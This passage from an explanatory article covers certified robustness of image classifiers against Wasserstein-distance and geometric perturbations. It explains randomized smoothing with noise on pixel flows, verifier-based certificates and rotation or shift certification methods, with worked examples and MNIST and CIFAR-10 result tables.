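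The proof relies on the shape of the noise, which ensures that changing the flows by a total of ρ changes the probability density of any given noisy copy by a factor of at most e^(√2 ρ/σ). The probability of each class therefore changes by at most the same factor. In the worst case, p_A falls by this factor and p_B rises by it, which accounts for the 2 in the exponent.

Suppose that σ is 0.01, p_A is 0.95 and all other classes together have 0.05. The ratio is 19, so

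ρ = σ/(2√2) × ln 19 = 0.0035 × 2.94 ≈ 0.0104

Dividing by √2 gives a radius of 0.0074 for straight-line ground cost. At the edge of this ball, the worst case the proof allows is a tie, where p_A falls and p_B rises to 0.218.

The theorem is conservative in this example. If the other classes together have at most 0.218, class A must have at least 0.782. Class A is guaranteed to win until the others could reach one half, which happens at ρ = (σ/√2) × ln(1/(2 × 0.05)) ≈ 0.0163. The same votes therefore support a radius more than 50% larger than the theorem gives.

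The guarantee is statistical, because the program only estimates p_A from a sample. Levine and Feizi report all their results at 95% confidence. Each certificate takes 11,000 runs of the network.

### How large are the certified radii?

The table shows MNIST results for several noise levels, next to those for ordinary 1-norm smoothing, which adds independent Laplace noise to each pixel. At least half of the test images are classified correctly and certified at the median radius. All radii use straight-line ground cost.

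| σ | Accuracy, noise on flows | Median radius | Accuracy, noise on pixels | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

The best median radius is 0.0132, on a scale where shifting the whole digit by one pixel is a distance of 1. The two ground costs are equal for horizontal and vertical moves, so for these we can undo the division by √2 and get 0.0187, or 1/54 of a one-pixel shift. This is enough to move the mass of about two white pixels to the pixels next to them.

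On CIFAR-10, the best median radius is 0.000223, with an accuracy of 77.6%. With less noise, accuracy rises to 87.0% and the median radius falls to 0.000101. In an evenly lit image, even the larger radius only allows about one of the 3,072 colour values to move to a neighbouring pixel. The smallest radius Wu and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 attacks was 0.001, more than four times the larger of these two radii.

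More noise gives a larger radius for the same votes, but it also makes the network's votes less reliable. With less noise, the number of votes limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on p_A is only 99.97%, which caps the radius at about 2.03σ. For σ = 0.005 the cap is 0.0101, which equals the median in the table. Ten times as many votes would raise the cap by only 28%, because the radius depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The tighter argument above would help more, raising the best MNIST median from 0.0132 to about 0.023.

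Adding noise to the flows works better than adding it to the pixels, partly because the certified radius shrinks less when converted to Wasserstein distance. Moving mass δ from one pixel to another lowers the first by δ and raises the second by δ, which changes the image by 2δ in the 1-norm. Converting a 1-norm certificate therefore halves its radius, whereas converting the flow certificate divides its radius by only √2.

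This accounts for a factor of 1.4, but the best medians differ by a factor of 2.1. Levine and Feizi attribute the rest to the network, which finds noisy flows easier to cope with. In a patch of k by k pixels, independent noise on every pixel gives the total brightness a variance of k²σ². With noise on the flows, exchanges inside the patch cancel out and only those across its border matter, so the variance is 4kσ². For a patch ten pixels wide, the standard deviation falls from 10σ to 6.3σ. (For patches narrower than four pixels, the noise on flows is the stronger of the two.)

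Ordinary smoothing still gives a stronger guarantee when mass moves four pixels or more. Its best median radius, 0.0062, comes from a limit on how much mass moves, regardless of distance, whereas the flow certificate allows less mass the farther it moves.

Levine and Feizi also ran the 2019 attack of Wong and colleagues on the smoothed MNIST classifier. The median radius at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. The attack was weak, but on a standard classifier, Hu and colleagues' stronger version still needed about a third of the radius. Most of the gap probably comes from the certificate being conservative or from weaknesses that no attack has found. Under the 2019 attack, the smoothed classifier did better than an undefended one, but at large radii it did worse than an adversarially trained one.

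### Equal mass and valid pixels

Every flow moves mass from one pixel to another, so the noise never changes the total mass. Dimming an image is no longer a loophole if the classifier receives the scaled image, because a digit and its dimmed copy are then the same input. If a program restores the original brightness before classifying, the certificate covers only images with the same total mass.

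For colour images, Levine and Feizi require each channel's total to stay the same, which also prevents the colour from changing at zero distance.

The noise pushes pixel values outside their valid range. An inner pixel has four flows, so at σ = 0.01 its noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, twice the mass of a typical white pixel. Many black pixels become negative. The certificate still holds, because the noisy copies are only an internal step and every valid image in the ball is still covered. But the proof doesn't use the fact that real pixels lie between black and white, so the certificate also covers impossible images, which can make the certified radius smaller than necessary.

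### Certificates without noise

Wegel and colleagues use the flows without a vote. They merge the step that applies flows to a fixed reference image into the network's first layer, which is possible because that step is linear. The new network takes flows as input, and existing verifiers for the 1-norm can certify it.

This avoids the problem with pixel intervals, because the first intervals now come after the first layer. Suppose a unit in that layer multiplies two neighbouring pixels by weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Moving a mass of 0.01 between them changes the unit's output by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. In general, the output changes by at most the radius times the largest difference between neighbouring weights. If a unit adds up all the pixels, its output doesn't change, whereas pixel intervals would let it range from its value for an all-black image to its value for an all-white one.

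Wegel and colleagues can also exclude flows that would make a pixel negative. In their example with a linear classifier, this makes the certified radius about 1.6 times as large. A verifier that never misses a valid proof would certify the largest safe radius. They did not include the upper limit at white, an equally simple constraint that would fit the same method.

On a three-layer MNIST network with about 98% accuracy, their certified radii were around four times those from smoothing, but still only a few hundredths of a one-pixel shift. They don't claim their method is better in general, because their verifier scales very badly with network depth, while smoothing treats the network as a black box.

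*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* adapts the smoothing method to heart recordings, where it improved accuracy under attack somewhat but had limited effect in many cases. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) prove a bound on a classifier's average accuracy when the whole data distribution shifts by a limited Wasserstein distance. This guarantee doesn't certify individual images.

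### Shifts and rotations as parameters

A rotation has one parameter and a shift has two, so certifying them directly is much easier than certifying a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain them. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a method that doesn't use random noise. It divides the range of rotation angles into small intervals. Within each interval, it bounds every pixel's value as a function of the angle between two straight lines, then passes these bounds to a verifier.

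Bounds on single pixels work for rotations because a pixel's value changes little when the image turns by one degree. On MNIST, splitting the range of angles into six-degree slices certified 86% of the images for all rotations up to 30 degrees, and one-degree slices certified 98%. Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for the method it builds on, although the older method ran without a graphics processor. Slicing is infeasible for a Wasserstein ball around an MNIST digit because 1,512 flows would have to be sliced at once.

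Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, take a vote over randomly rotated copies. For normally distributed noise on the angle, the certified radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 30 degrees and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the radius is 49 degrees.

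This formula assumes that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the combined angle. On a pixel grid they don't, because each rotation has to interpolate between pixels, so rotating an image by 10 degrees and back returns a slightly blurred copy. Fischer and colleagues bound this error and add pixel noise to make the classifier insensitive to it. The noise lowers accuracy, but the method can certify an image that was already rotated when the program received it. They correctly certified 91 of 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees.

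*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the error by letting the attacker change only the parameter, so the program always rotates the original image once. A deployed classifier usually doesn't have the original, so the method's higher figures come with a weaker guarantee. The table shows the share of test images that each method certified with the correct class.

| Method | Rotation up to 30°, MNIST | Rotation up to 10°, CIFAR-10 | Shift, MNIST |
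|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 85% | 30% | 49% at 1.4 pixels |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 97% | 92% | 99% at 5 pixels |
| Cohen and colleagues | 98% | 65% | 98% at 1 pixel in each direction |

The networks and training methods differ, and Cohen and colleagues tested only 100 images per dataset, so the table isn't a ranking. But a one-pixel shift is within reach of all three methods and far outside every certified Wasserstein ball.

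However, each certificate covers only the transformations specified in it. The guarantee does not cover a digit that has been rotated by five degrees and has one extra speck. Later methods cover more transformations. For example, *General Lipschitz (2023)* certifies robustness to a shift combined with a change of contrast.

Alfarra and colleagues also tried to certify robustness to every possible displacement of the pixels, and had the same difficulty as the Wasserstein certificates. They certified 90% of MNIST digits against displacements whose Euclidean norm over the whole image was at most 2 pixels. Shifting the whole image by one pixel displaces all 784 pixels, which gives a norm of √784 = 28, fourteen times as large.

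*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness (2020)* comes closer to the smooth perturbation set that Hu and colleagues wanted. It limits how far any pixel moves and how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ. A shift moves every pixel equally, so even the strictest smoothness limit allows it. But Alfarra and colleagues note that the method requires solving an optimisation problem, which restricts it to small networks and datasets.

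Guarantees for larger photographs are still weak. Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for rotations of up to 5 degrees. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies (2026)* certifies robustness to image changes caused by camera movement. It tests a classifier that shows pilots whether a runway is visible, and which had no robustness training. It certifies only 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of one degree.
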